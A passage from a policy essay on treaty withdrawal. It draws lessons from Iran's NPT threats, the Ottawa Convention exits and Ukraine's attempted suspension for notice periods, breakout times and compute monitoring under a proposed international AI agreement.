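Iran has repeatedly threatened to leave the NPT since 2018, when the United States abandoned an agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. The threats became more serious after American and Israeli forces attacked Iran in February 2026. In September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had not decided whether to leave and that its choice would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). He added that Iran still honoured the late Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons. By November he was suggesting that Iran could leave if the fighting resumed.

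Members of parliament have pushed harder. In September one of them submitted an urgent proposal to withdraw, arguing that membership now brought Iran nothing but harm. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reports that another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal. Ardestani thought even debating withdrawal could harm the country, so Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, which is the behaviour a notice period is supposed to prevent.

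On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that members had registered several withdrawal bills and could act on them quickly once the leadership agreed (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026). Passing a bill would not by itself take Iran out of the treaty, because the three-month notice period would begin only when Iran notified the other parties and the Security Council.

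Iran could make a stronger case for leaving than North Korea did. Joyner thought in 2012 that its reasons were at least as good as those the United States gave for leaving the ABM Treaty, and Evans reached a similar view in 2021. Both wrote before the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. Such attacks are plainly related to the treaty's subject matter, and they are much easier to call extraordinary than an annual military exercise is. Yet Iran remains a party after eight years of threatening to leave. Its government can bargain with the threat, and would lose that leverage by leaving.

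### What would count as an extraordinary event in AI

Under an AI agreement that used the NPT's withdrawal test, as the MIRI draft proposes, three events seem especially likely to make a party consider leaving.

**A non-party nears the frontier.** The Americans had a similar worry about China in 1963. Such an event clearly concerns the agreement's subject matter, and a party could invoke it even if everyone had foreseen it. But under Article X.1 the events must already "have jeopardized" the state's interests, and Brazil tried and failed to extend this to dangers that might arise later. Waiting for the danger to arrive would be very risky for a party to an AI agreement, since 1,000 H100 chips at full speed would take about 12 days to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. In practice the party would probably argue that the outsider's preparations already endangered it. The argument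 would succeed because the party itself decides, which means a party could also leave over a rumour.

**Another party is caught cheating.** American officials named violations by others as a ground for leaving when they negotiated the NPT, and hardly anyone would object to it. A self-judging clause, which lets each party decide for itself whether the ground is met, would help an honest party. Under the MIRI draft, a founder that cheated might use its veto in the technical body to block a formal finding against itself, but the other founder could still leave based on its own evidence. However, such a clause also helps a party that cheats, because it can announce its departure when inspectors close in, as North Korea did. And a government that simply wanted to leave could accuse its rival based on intelligence it declined to share.

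A research breakthrough could make the limits obsolete. If a new training method needed a hundredth of the compute, a run of 10²² FLOP could produce what now takes 10²⁴. The draft doesn't require advance approval for a run that small, and nobody would have broken a rule. The nearest precedent is the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which also rested on changed circumstances. A sudden breakthrough would probably qualify as grounds for withdrawal too.

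Steady yearly improvement in algorithms is harder to classify, because a party would have no single event to name. A government that explained a breakthrough in detail in its statement of reasons might also teach others how to repeat it.

Leaving would be a poor response to a breakthrough. If dangerous AI had become cheaper to build, the parties would need to lower the limits, which the MIRI draft allows. The state most tempted to leave would be the one that had made the breakthrough and wanted to use it.

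### Would a stricter test hold?

Negotiators could return to the 1963 idea of listing the permitted grounds for withdrawal. An AI agreement could name events that inspectors can check, such as a training run above the limit by a non-party. Such a list would exclude complaints about military exercises. But it would also stop a party from leaving over a danger that nobody had thought of, and a government that foresaw this might refuse to join.

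In 2004, Germany proposed that a state in breach of the NPT should not be able to withdraw from it. North Korea's case shows how hard this rule would be to apply. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, but the IAEA's board did not find it in breach until April. To work, the rule would also have to cover states under investigation, and a rival could then keep a party from leaving just by accusing it of a breach.

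A council could instead review the state's reasons and decide whether it may leave. This might work for smaller members, although North Korea escaped stronger action largely because China did not want it. It would not work for the United States or China, because either can veto UN Security Council decisions and could block decisions in the MIRI draft's Executive Council. Even if a departing founder lost its vote, only the other founder could realistically enforce a refusal, and that founder would also be free to leave.

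A more modest review looks more promising. In 2004 a panel of former leaders and ministers, appointed by the UN Secretary-General, recommended that any notice of withdrawal from the NPT should trigger an immediate check on whether the state had complied. An AI agreement could do the same by sending inspectors to count chips and examine training records as soon as a party gave notice. The party would remain free to leave, but the others would learn whether it had broken the agreement before giving notice. This builds on what the IAEA did well in North Korea, but inspectors would again be able to check only the places they knew about and could enter.

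The drafters could also close two gaps that North Korea used. Asada argues that Article X.1 makes notice a duty rather than a condition of withdrawal, so a state that gives improper notice breaks a rule but still leaves. An AI agreement could provide that a withdrawal takes effect only after the full notice period has run and the state has explained its reasons. It could also require a state that suspends or cancels its notice to begin a new full notice period if it later decides to leave. Under that rule, North Korea's announcement of 10 January 2003 would have given other governments three months to respond instead of one day.

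## Leaving because a rival never joined: the Ottawa Convention

North Korea left the NPT after inspectors found evidence of its violations. The five European states that left the Ottawa Convention in 2025 and 2026 did so because Russia, which never joined the landmine ban, was using mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Parties to an AI agreement could face a similar choice if one capable state stayed outside.

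### What Article 20 allows

The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them. It applies in both war and peace and has no end date. Article 19 rules out reservations, so a state cannot join while keeping a minefield on one dangerous border.

Article 20 is the withdrawal clause. According to the treaty text on the website of UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, a departing state must notify all other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and give "a full explanation" of its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. But if the state is "engaged in an armed conflict" on that date, it stays bound until the conflict ends. The NPT permits withdrawal only when extraordinary events jeopardise a state's supreme interests, but it requires just three months' notice and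 has no wartime rule.

The wartime rule is fairly clearly meant to stop a party from dropping the ban just when it begins to matter, since armies want mines most when they are fighting. The rule is also blunt, because it applies equally to aggressors and victims, and the text does not define "armed conflict" or exclude small or distant wars. It depends only on whether the state is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, so a state at peace when it gives notice can be held in the treaty if it is attacked five months later.

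### How five states left

No state had ever withdrawn from the convention, which had been in force since 1999, until the Baltic states, Finland and Poland did so.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 March 2025 | The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly propose leaving |
| 1 April 2025 | Finland says it will start the process too |
| Mid-April 2025 | Latvia's parliament is the first to vote for withdrawal |
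| June 2025 | The parliaments of Finland (on 19 June) and Poland approve withdrawal |
| 27 June 2025 | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania give notice |
| 10 July 2025 | Finland gives notice |
| 20 August 2025 | Poland gives notice |
| 27 December 2025 | The three Baltic withdrawals take effect |
| 10 January 2026 | Finland's withdrawal takes effect |
| 20 February 2026 | Poland's withdrawal takes effect |

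All five states gave notice of withdrawal within eight weeks of each other. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) describes each parliament's approval process as formal but rushed.

In explaining Lithuania's withdrawal, its Ministry of National Defence said that Russia was outside the treaty, had vast stocks of mines and was using them against Ukraine, a party to the treaty. It described mines as a fairly cheap way to slow infantry and strengthen a defensive line. The ministry also said that the threat had changed fundamentally since Lithuania ratified the convention in 2003, so the treaty now limited how the country could defend itself. Finland's parliament also cited worsening security and Russia's use of mines in Ukraine, according to UNITED24 Media's *Finland to reintroduce anti-personnel mines after Ottawa Treaty withdrawal in 2026*.

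Russia was already outside the convention when Lithuania joined, so its absence alone cannot explain the exits. Lithuania could accept an armed neighbour outside the ban as long as an attack seemed unlikely. The invasion of Ukraine made an attack seem much more likely and showed that Russia would use mines in one.

Whether mines would help much is disputed. In *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), an NTB news agency report in Teknisk Ukeblad, Raymond Johansen, who heads the aid and demining group Norwegian People's Aid, says mines have very limited value in modern war and harm almost only civilians. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry as saying that Russia's mass use of mines has given the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage". Both the group and the ministry have an interest in the answer. The treaty's survival depended more on what the exposed governments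 believed than on who was right.

Plans to produce mines followed quickly. Norwegian People's Aid says that Poland intends to buy nearly 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers and that Finland plans to make one million from 2028. Finland had finished destroying a stockpile of one million mines in 2015, and Poland had destroyed slightly more than one million by 2016. Finland and Lithuania want to supply Ukraine as well as themselves, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*, which relays Reuters. Poland has also considered exporting mines to Ukraine and plans to lay them along its own eastern border, according to a Reuters report carried by Common Dreams.

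Many governments and campaigners objected, but nobody imposed a penalty. The UN Secretary-General said he was "gravely concerned", a group of African states led by South Africa asked the five departing states to reconsider, and 101 Nobel laureates, including former Polish president Lech Wałęsa, warned against leaving. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the parties expressed "regret". Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Even some campaigners sympathised with the departing states. The demining charity MAG acknowledged their "legitimate fears" of Russia while asking them to keep to the treaty's norms and eventually rejoin.

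By late November 2026, none of the five had rejoined and no other state had left. The convention had 166 parties before the exits and now has 162, counting Lebanon, which joined in 2026 while involved in an armed conflict.

### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine had more reason than any of the five to want mines. On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said he had signed a decree proposing withdrawal, but under Article 20 the withdrawal could not have taken effect before the war ended, even with parliament's approval. In July Ukraine instead told the other parties that it was suspending "the operation" of the treaty.

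Ukraine argues that a state may suspend its obligations during an international armed conflict (UN News, 2025). The general law of treaties gives this argument a little support. The Vienna Convention does not settle how the outbreak of war affects a treaty, and a state that can show a fundamental change of circumstances may suspend a treaty instead of leaving it.

Neither point helps Ukraine much. The Ottawa Convention governs what armies do in war, so its drafters can hardly have failed to foresee war, and Article 20 states that a party at war stays bound. Ukraine cannot rely on Russia's conduct as a breach either, because Russia never joined the treaty.

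The other parties rejected the move. The final report of their December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations". It also called on Ukraine to "further engage" within the treaty's framework. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, calls the attempted suspension unlawful.

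A treaty can be suspended under its own terms or by agreement among all its parties. A state that suspends a treaty on its own authority comes closer to withdrawing. It still calls itself a party but claims to be free of its duties, without serving a notice period or meeting the conditions for withdrawal. Drafters who restrict withdrawal therefore also need to specify whether a party may suspend the treaty. The Ottawa Convention has no provision on suspension, and Ukraine used that gap to suspend the convention on its own authority.

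The wartime rule seems to have had little effect on the fighting. Human Rights Watch says that Ukraine has used anti-personnel mines since 2022 and received more from the United States in 2024, both in violation of the treaty. The rule may still have some value because the other parties still consider Ukraine a party. When the war ends, it will be bound again without a new vote to rejoin, whereas each of the five would have to decide to rejoin.

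### Did each exit make the next one easier?

The European exits resemble a cascade, in which a rival outside the treaty uses the banned weapon, the neighbours most exposed to it leave together, and each departure makes the next easier. A government that leaves with others shares the criticism and looks less like a lawbreaker. It may also find mines easier to get, because the treaty bars parties from transferring them to anyone, while a former party can sell them to its neighbours. Lithuania's defence minister, Dovilė Šakalienė, stressed that her country was acting together with Poland, Latvia, Estonia and Finland.

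A simpler explanation is that the war alone caused every exit. All five states are near Russia and saw the same invasion, so each might have left even if the others had stayed.

Invented numbers can illustrate how the two explanations differ. Suppose a state that leaves alone suffers 10 units of damage from criticism and lost reputation, and that the damage falls by 2 for each other state that leaves. States A to D decide together, then E decides, then F.

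| State | Value of leaving | Cost of leaving alone | Cost once the others have moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 4 | Leaves |
| B | 7 | 10 | 4 | Leaves |
| C | 6 | 10 | 4 | Leaves |
| D | 5 | 10 | 4 | Leaves |
| E | 4 | 10 | 2 | Leaves |
| F | −1 | 10 | 0 | Stays |

No state would leave alone, because even A values leaving at less than 10. When four leave together, all four gain and E follows. F thinks mines would do it more harm than good, so it stays even when there is no penalty for leaving. If every state valued leaving at 6 less before the war, none of the first four would have gained from a joint exit then. In this example, the states left because of both the war and the coordination. If the war alone had been enough, each state would have valued leaving at more than 10.

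The timing fits the example reasonably well. Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, but for the next three years no state announced that it would leave. Then four governments moved to leave on the same day, and Finland followed two weeks later. If each government had been responding to the war separately, their decisions would probably have been more spread out. But slow deliberation could also explain the delay, and governments that share intelligence and military plans may reach the same conclusion at about the same time.

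Like the five countries that left, Norway borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the treaty. Neither the war nor the departure of five allies was therefore enough to make every exposed neighbour leave. Lebanon's decision to join also shows that a country can want the ban even during a conflict.

The war was almost certainly necessary for the exits, since all five governments cited it and no country had left before. Coordination probably explains why the exits came close together. The evidence is weakest that each exit made the next easier, because only Finland announced its decision after seeing others move, and it might have left anyway. Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban* records fears of a slippery slope, but nine months after Poland's exit took effect, only neighbours of Russia had left.

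### What stigma achieved without trade penalties

The campaign for the convention set out to make mines shameful everywhere, including in countries that did not join. Its founders had given up on UN talks in which every state had to agree, and they wrote a complete ban without several of the largest mine users. The treaty does not require parties to restrict other trade with non-parties, and it allows non-parties to attend its meetings as observers. Pressure on non-parties comes mainly from publicity and the example of the members, 94 of which have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

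The United States offers the best evidence that stigma can restrain a country outside the treaty. It never joined, arguing that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula. But as Abramson recounts, it made no new mines, used them only once after the treaty took effect (in Afghanistan in 2002), and became the largest funder of mine clearance. It also exported none until 2024.

The treaty did not cause all of this. Landmine Monitor (2025) notes that the transfer of mines to Ukraine in 2024 ended a 32-year US export moratorium. The United States therefore adopted the moratorium in about 1992, five years before governments signed the treaty, though stigma may have helped it last.

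American restraint also depended on who was president. Bill Clinton championed a ban early on but did not join it, and later presidents repeatedly changed the policy. Joe Biden adopted a restrictive policy in 2022, then made an exception for Ukraine in 2024. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 policy in a memo that lets the United States deploy mines anywhere in the world. Commanders may decide when to use "non-persistent" mines, which the convention also bans. A party to the convention would have had to give six months' notice and explain its withdrawal to the Security Council before making the same change.

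Elsewhere, non-parties have a mixed record on producing and using mines. The 2025 *Landmine Monitor* lists 12 of the then 31 non-parties as producers, although only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seem to be actively producing them. Myanmar and Russia used mines extensively. The 2026 edition again names Russia as both a user and an apparent producer. In Myanmar both the army and the militias fighting it use mines widely, according to The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 1,891 people there in 2025, out of at least 6,929 worldwide.

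Stigma seems to work best on governments that have little use for the weapon or that care about their standing with the treaty's members. It did not restrain Russia or Myanmar's army once they were fighting wars they considered vital. It also failed to keep five members in the treaty, even though they had accepted the norm for years and had strong democratic institutions and active civil societies.

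A non-party building frontier AI would probably feel even less shame. Mines are cheap weapons with modest military value, and they leave visible victims, many of them children. A powerful AI model could bring a country large profits and military advantages, and its dangers might stay hypothetical until they became severe. Campaigners could try to make secret or reckless training disgraceful, but they would be asking governments to give up far more than the use of mines.

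### What a wartime lock-in would mean for AI

An AI agreement could copy Article 20 and keep its members bound during any armed conflict. A government at war would be strongly tempted to build the most powerful AI it could and would have little patience for safety testing, so losing a member then could be much worse than losing one in peacetime.

The Ottawa wording would suit the United States badly, however. The United States fought in Afghanistan for almost twenty years, and in February 2026 it attacked Iran. Under a rule that covered every armed conflict, it could have been unable to leave a treaty for most of this century because of wars unrelated to the treaty's subject. The Senate would be unlikely to approve such a rule, and China would have little reason to insist on one that might also keep China from leaving.

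Negotiators could limit the lock-in to wars between parties, or to wars in which a party was using advanced AI. But in a war between the United States and China, each would probably expel the other's inspectors within days and assume the other was cheating. The lock-in would then keep both legally bound, with neither able to check the other's compliance. It might do more good in a short or limited conflict, when both governments still wanted the agreement to survive.

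A rule that blocks withdrawal during war also rewards states that leave early. The Baltic states, Finland and Poland gave notice while they were at peace, and their withdrawals took effect six months later. Ukraine was already at war and could not lawfully leave. Other governments would learn from this to leave at the first sign of danger, before fighting starts. In an AI agreement, such a rule might therefore cause some of the exits it was meant to prevent. A crisis over Taiwan could set off notices of withdrawal even if nobody had fired a shot, and rivals could read those notices as preparation for war.

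A lock-in would also be unfair if an outsider with powerful AI attacked a party, because it would bind the victim but not the attacker. Ukraine's response suggests that a government in that position will find another way out and that the other parties will be reluctant to punish it, so the lock-in might not hold. A narrower rule could release a party attacked by a non-party. But each side in a war usually claims to be the victim, so someone would have to decide who had started it.

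### One capable state outside

A cascade of withdrawals would be far more dangerous to an AI agreement than it has been to the Ottawa Convention. The landmine ban still has 162 parties after five exits, and its value to a country such as Peru has barely changed. Only a few states can train frontier models, so if one of them stayed outside and a single important party left in response, the agreement might not restrain any of the states that matter.

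The founders of the MIRI draft would be the two states most able to build dangerous AI, whereas the Ottawa Convention began without the largest military powers. Including both states from the start is a sensible precaution against having powerful rivals outside the treaty, a problem that landmine campaigners accepted. It would work only while no third state could develop frontier AI.

Departures from an AI agreement would also affect the remaining parties differently. Lithuania's mines do not threaten Norway, so its exit gave Norway no new reason to leave. A state that left an AI agreement to catch up with an outsider would become a second possible threat to everyone still inside. In the earlier example, suppose A leaves alone for reasons of its own. With mines, B would then lose 8 and gain 7 by leaving, so it would stay. With AI, suppose each exit also raises the gain from leaving by 2 for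 those that remain. B would then gain 9, so it would leave. C would then gain 10 and lose 6 by leaving, and the rest would follow, including F, which initially had nothing to gain by leaving.

These numbers overstate the danger in one respect. Any country can buy or make mines, but a party without chips, researchers or large data centres could not build frontier AI just by leaving. The cascade of withdrawals would therefore mainly involve the few parties that could compete. Smaller members might still leave to sell land, power or components to those competitors, though they would have less reason to hurry.

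Parties could try to prevent a cascade of withdrawals by giving exposed members an alternative to leaving. The Ottawa Convention offers help with clearing mines but none with defending a border, so a frightened government had to choose between full compliance and withdrawal. An AI agreement could require an emergency meeting when a non-party approached the frontier of AI capability, and allow the parties to raise their limits together, under inspection, for a fixed time. This would probably appeal to governments that mainly fear falling behind a rival.

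Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would be catastrophic whoever built it, so a joint relaxation would not satisfy them. In their view, it would only make the race more orderly. They would want the parties to stop the outsider instead. The more a government agrees with them, the less reason it has to leave because a rival never joined, since joining the race would add to the danger it fears.

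## Notice periods and the time needed to break out

A notice period sets how long a departing state stays bound by a treaty. Breakout time is how long a state would need, starting from what the agreement allows, to reach the capability it forbids. Negotiators choose the notice period, but breakout time depends on equipment and knowledge and can shrink while the treaty text stays the same.

The notice period and the breakout time have to be considered together because the other parties need time to find out what a departing state is doing, agree on a response and carry it out. If that takes ten months and the treaty requires three months' notice, breaking out must take at least another seven. Notice is also much less useful if the departing state can prepare to break out during that period.

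Suppose a state needs 12 months to break out, spending 11 building a data centre and one training the model. The treaty bans the training but allows the building. The table shows how long the other parties would have between learning of the danger and the breakout.

| What the state does | With 4 months' notice | With 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gives notice and waits for release before building | 16 months | 24 months |
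| Gives notice and builds at once | 12 months | 13 months |
| Cheats, and the others find out after 8 months | 4 months | 4 months |

Tripling the notice period helps a great deal against a state that waits before building, but it adds only one month if the state starts building at once and makes no difference if the state cheats.

### The Iran deal's one-year margin

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, is the best-known agreement built around a breakout time. Its negotiators defined this narrowly, as the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. That time depends on a country's enrichment capacity and on the amount and quality of the uranium it starts with (Congressional Research Service, *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, 2026). The negotiators could therefore choose a minimum breakout time and work out the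 physical limits needed to maintain it. They chose a minimum of one year, to be maintained for at least ten years.

Iran was allowed to install 6,104 first-generation centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, but could enrich with only 5,060 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of the gas, enriched to 3.67 per cent. Bombs use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

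In 2015, Iran was two to three months from having the material for a bomb. President Barack Obama told NPR (2015) that the deal was meant to give the United States more than a year to respond if Iran decided to "kick out all the inspectors, break the seals and go for a bomb". He conceded that this margin could fall almost to zero after about 13 years, once Iran had faster centrifuges. The margin did not depend on Iran announcing anything, so it protected even against an overnight exit.

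The one-year figure left out the time Iran would have needed to turn the gas into a metal core, build a working explosive device around it and fit the device to a missile. American intelligence thought the steps needed to build a testable device would take about a year, though Iran could work on them while it enriched the uranium. The Arms Control Association also doubts that any country would abandon the NPT for a single untested bomb. These omissions made the estimate cautious. A more worrying omission was secret facilities, which American intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use than the ones it had declared. Centrifuge limits at known sites could not prevent such a "sneak-out", so the deal relied on inspections to catch it.

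Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019, the year after the United States left. By December 2020 breakout time had fallen to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). In March 2022 an American official estimated it at as little as one week. Breakout time therefore took more than two years to fall that far, probably in part because Iran expanded its programme in steps.

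American officials also said that a return to the old limits would no longer restore the full year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, because a state's researchers would keep what they had learned from using its chips even if inspectors removed the chips.

### Three proposals for AI

Finke derives a four-month notice period from a scenario in which a non-party that was well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre to house them. Finke wants the parties to have time to stay ahead of it. The period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, rather than the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one, which would take 12. Finke takes both figures from the research group Epoch AI.

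Four months' notice is fairly short by treaty standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements whose notice periods Koremenos and Nau analysed. But it is a month longer than the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention require. Finke's appendix misstates the NPT's three-month period as six months.

The calculation works only if a party detects the construction and gives notice on the day the work begins. A party that took two months to detect it would remain bound for two months after the outsider had finished. Finke also assumes a limit so high that reaching it takes roughly one large American data centre. The MIRI draft's limit is far lower, and Finke acknowledges that construction could be quicker at a smaller scale.

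Scher and colleagues are more concerned about the state that leaves. They chose a 12-month notice period, the same as in the Outer Space Treaty, to give the remaining parties time to oversee the removal of that state's chips. The draft also lets the Executive Council cap annual chip production, because a party could otherwise stockpile chips and then leave.

Scher and colleagues considered a more drastic way to gain time, in which governments would dismantle all AI chips and the factories that make them. A rogue state might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They decided against this because people would lose the use of existing AI, and because they think inspectors can monitor the chips instead.

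A third proposal, from September 2026, uses the Iran deal's method. The parties would limit models and chips so that a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The argument for such a wide margin is that forecasts of AI progress are unreliable. A badly wrong forecast might leave the parties one year if they had aimed for three, but only four months if they had aimed for one. Keeping this margin would place heavy demands on the parties. They might have to destroy the strongest existing models, because a rogue team could use them to build their successors, and they would have to tighten the limits whenever someone published a better training method.

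| Proposal | Period | Basis | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | 4 months' notice | Fastest construction of a frontier data centre | Parties that must answer an outsider |
| MIRI draft | 12 months' notice | Time to remove the leaver's capability | Parties that stay |
| September 2026 proposal | 2–3 years' breakout time | Time for governments to act, with a wide margin for error | Parties facing a secret or sudden breakout |

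Finke's notice period and the MIRI draft's would each work badly for the other's purpose. Suppose an outsider builds a data centre in four months. A party to the MIRI draft that gave notice on the first day would still be bound eight months after the outsider finished, and would have lost its own chips by the time it could leave. Under Finke's rule, a party that simply wanted to race could keep its data centres, and the other parties would have only four months to prepare.

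A treaty could include both periods, letting a party leave after four months if inspectors or the remaining parties confirmed that an outsider was approaching the limit, and after 12 months otherwise. The confirmation would have to come from someone other than the departing party, or every departing party would claim the shorter period. But the remaining parties might withhold confirmation to keep a member in, so such a clause would be hard to negotiate.

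Limits designed to ensure a long breakout time avoid this choice for parties, but they do little about states that never accepted them. Such a state starts from whatever chips and models it already has, and other countries can lengthen its breakout time only by denying it supplies or taking more forceful measures.

### How long a forbidden training run takes

A rough calculation shows how little time the chips themselves would provide. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that an H100 achieves 40 per cent of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so reaching the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP takes

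10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 29,000 chip-days.

The same work takes one chip 29,000 days or 29,000 chips one day. The table's last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily governments could find a cluster of each size.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Ease of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years | Hard |
| 100 | About 9½ months | Possibly quite hard |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
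| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |

Scher and colleagues give a time of two years for 16 chips, instead of five years, because they assume a less precise number format that roughly doubles the chip's speed, and 50 per cent utilisation instead of 40. On their assumptions, every time in the table would be about 60 per cent shorter.

A state that kept 29,000 chips could therefore pass the ceiling within a day of its release from the treaty. Twelve months' notice would delay this by a year but would not lengthen the training run. This is a strong argument for the MIRI draft's rule that a state must give up its large clusters before it leaves.

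The calculation covers only the final training run. Engineers also have to prepare data, write code and recover from failed attempts, although a state could do much of this before the agreement releases it. The run would also take longer than seven hours on 100,000 chips, because splitting a fairly small job among so many is inefficient.

More importantly, a model that passes the ceiling is not necessarily dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, for example, passed it in 2024. If danger began at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher, the training run would take about nine and a half months on 100,000 chips, or 29 days on a million. The Iran negotiators could calculate a breakout time with some confidence because they knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needs. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so AI negotiators would have to choose a margin without that figure.

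### Why breakout times shrink

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the pace Scher and colleagues cite, then in three years 16 chips could need about 67 days, instead of five years, to match a model trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, according to an estimate they quote.

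The MIRI draft would ban research of this kind, but the ban would be hard to enforce. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft was published, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Verification would become even harder if AI models did most of the research, because inspectors could no longer rely on tracking a few thousand people.

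AI models that assist with research can also shorten breakout times directly. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI is better than human scientists in every field. Without restraint, the period lasts 18 months, but the second half of the progress takes only about three months because better models and growing compute both speed up the work. If that is roughly right, a limit set halfway to a dangerous level of capability would leave much less than half the total time before AI reached that level. The 18-month figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from a measurement.

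Gan then supposes that two countries pause, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is longer than the original gap because the follower had been learning from the leader, and has less to learn from it as it catches up. Gan also assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. A follower that resumes after a year therefore needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that resumes after two years needs 5.7. If inspectors needed ten months to discover a secret programme, they would find one that began at the start of the pause before it caught up, but not one that began a year later.

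The shrinking window also makes deterrence more expensive. If monitoring would produce an average of m findings a month against a cheat, and the other country has w months in which a finding is still useful, the chance of catching the cheat in time is

1 − e^(−mw).

In Gan's example, cheating stops being worthwhile when mw reaches about 0.383, which corresponds to a 32 per cent chance of detection. Each country gains enough from the pause to pay for at most 0.056 findings a month. The window must therefore be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months, and it falls below that length after 18.9 months of the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause. Gan chose these inputs to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast dates.

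A 32 per cent chance of detection may be enough to deter a government that weighs gains against losses, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Anyone who thinks a single breakout could be fatal would want a much higher chance of detection. To cut a cheat's chance of success to 5 per cent, the countries would need about 0.25 findings a month at the start of the pause, roughly four and a half times what they would pay for in the example.

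In Gan's model, the window shrinks during the pause because the stock of chips keeps growing. A cap on chip production, like the one the MIRI draft allows, would slow the shrinking, and a complete freeze on production would stop it. Limiting production seems better than lengthening the notice period, which would not restrain a country that resumed work in secret.

### Sudden exit

In a sudden exit, a state leaves without notice or gives notice only after preparing in secret. North Korea, which claimed in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice, came close to doing both. In such cases, formal notice gives the other parties little or no useful time, so they need other sources of warning.

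The clearest warning would come from declared data centres. The MIRI draft puts inspectors and tamper-proof cameras there, and a state that expelled the inspectors or covered the cameras would immediately alarm everyone else. Undeclared sites are harder to watch, but large ones use enough power to be conspicuous. Scher points out that one H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them needs as much as a town. People can also provide warning. The draft would protect whistleblowers and track where former AI researchers work, so the other parties might notice if many of them disappeared into a government project.

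Evidence of a large training run is useful only if it arrives early. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that such a run is a fairly visible industrial event and can leave evidence before the model is finished. But if the parties detect the run only after the state has trained and copied the model, they have "information, not a warning". Daley therefore recommends that chips produce records of their use during training, and that the parties have a quick way to challenge suspicious records.

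The MIRI draft's procedures are fast for a treaty, but possibly too slow to stop a breakout. A party accused of a violation has five days to explain itself, while 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Parties update their chip registers only every 90 days. A state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's request, but the council has to agree to the request unanimously, so either founder could block an inspection of itself.

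More intrusive monitoring would give earlier warning, but governments have reasons to resist it. Daley notes that records of chip use could also show a rival how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which data centres do national security work. A government that feared this would restrict access, and its rival would then be less certain of that government's compliance and more likely to demand further access.

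Preparation could even begin before the agreement takes effect. Scher warns that a government expecting inspectors in a year might set up a secret data centre first. The MIRI draft then gives parties 120 days to declare their clusters. Any search would probably miss some hidden chips, but the number matters. A state with 1,000 hidden chips would need about a month to reach the ceiling, which gives the other parties some chance of noticing and responding. With 10,000 it would need three days. Inspectors could therefore do much of their job without finding every chip, as long as they kept hidden clusters small.

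## What a state owes after it leaves

Duties after exit are obligations that bind a state after its withdrawal from a treaty takes effect. They can concern what the state did or acquired as a member, or what it may do next. They differ from a notice period, which only delays the date when the state is free of the treaty.

| Duty | Nuclear example | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
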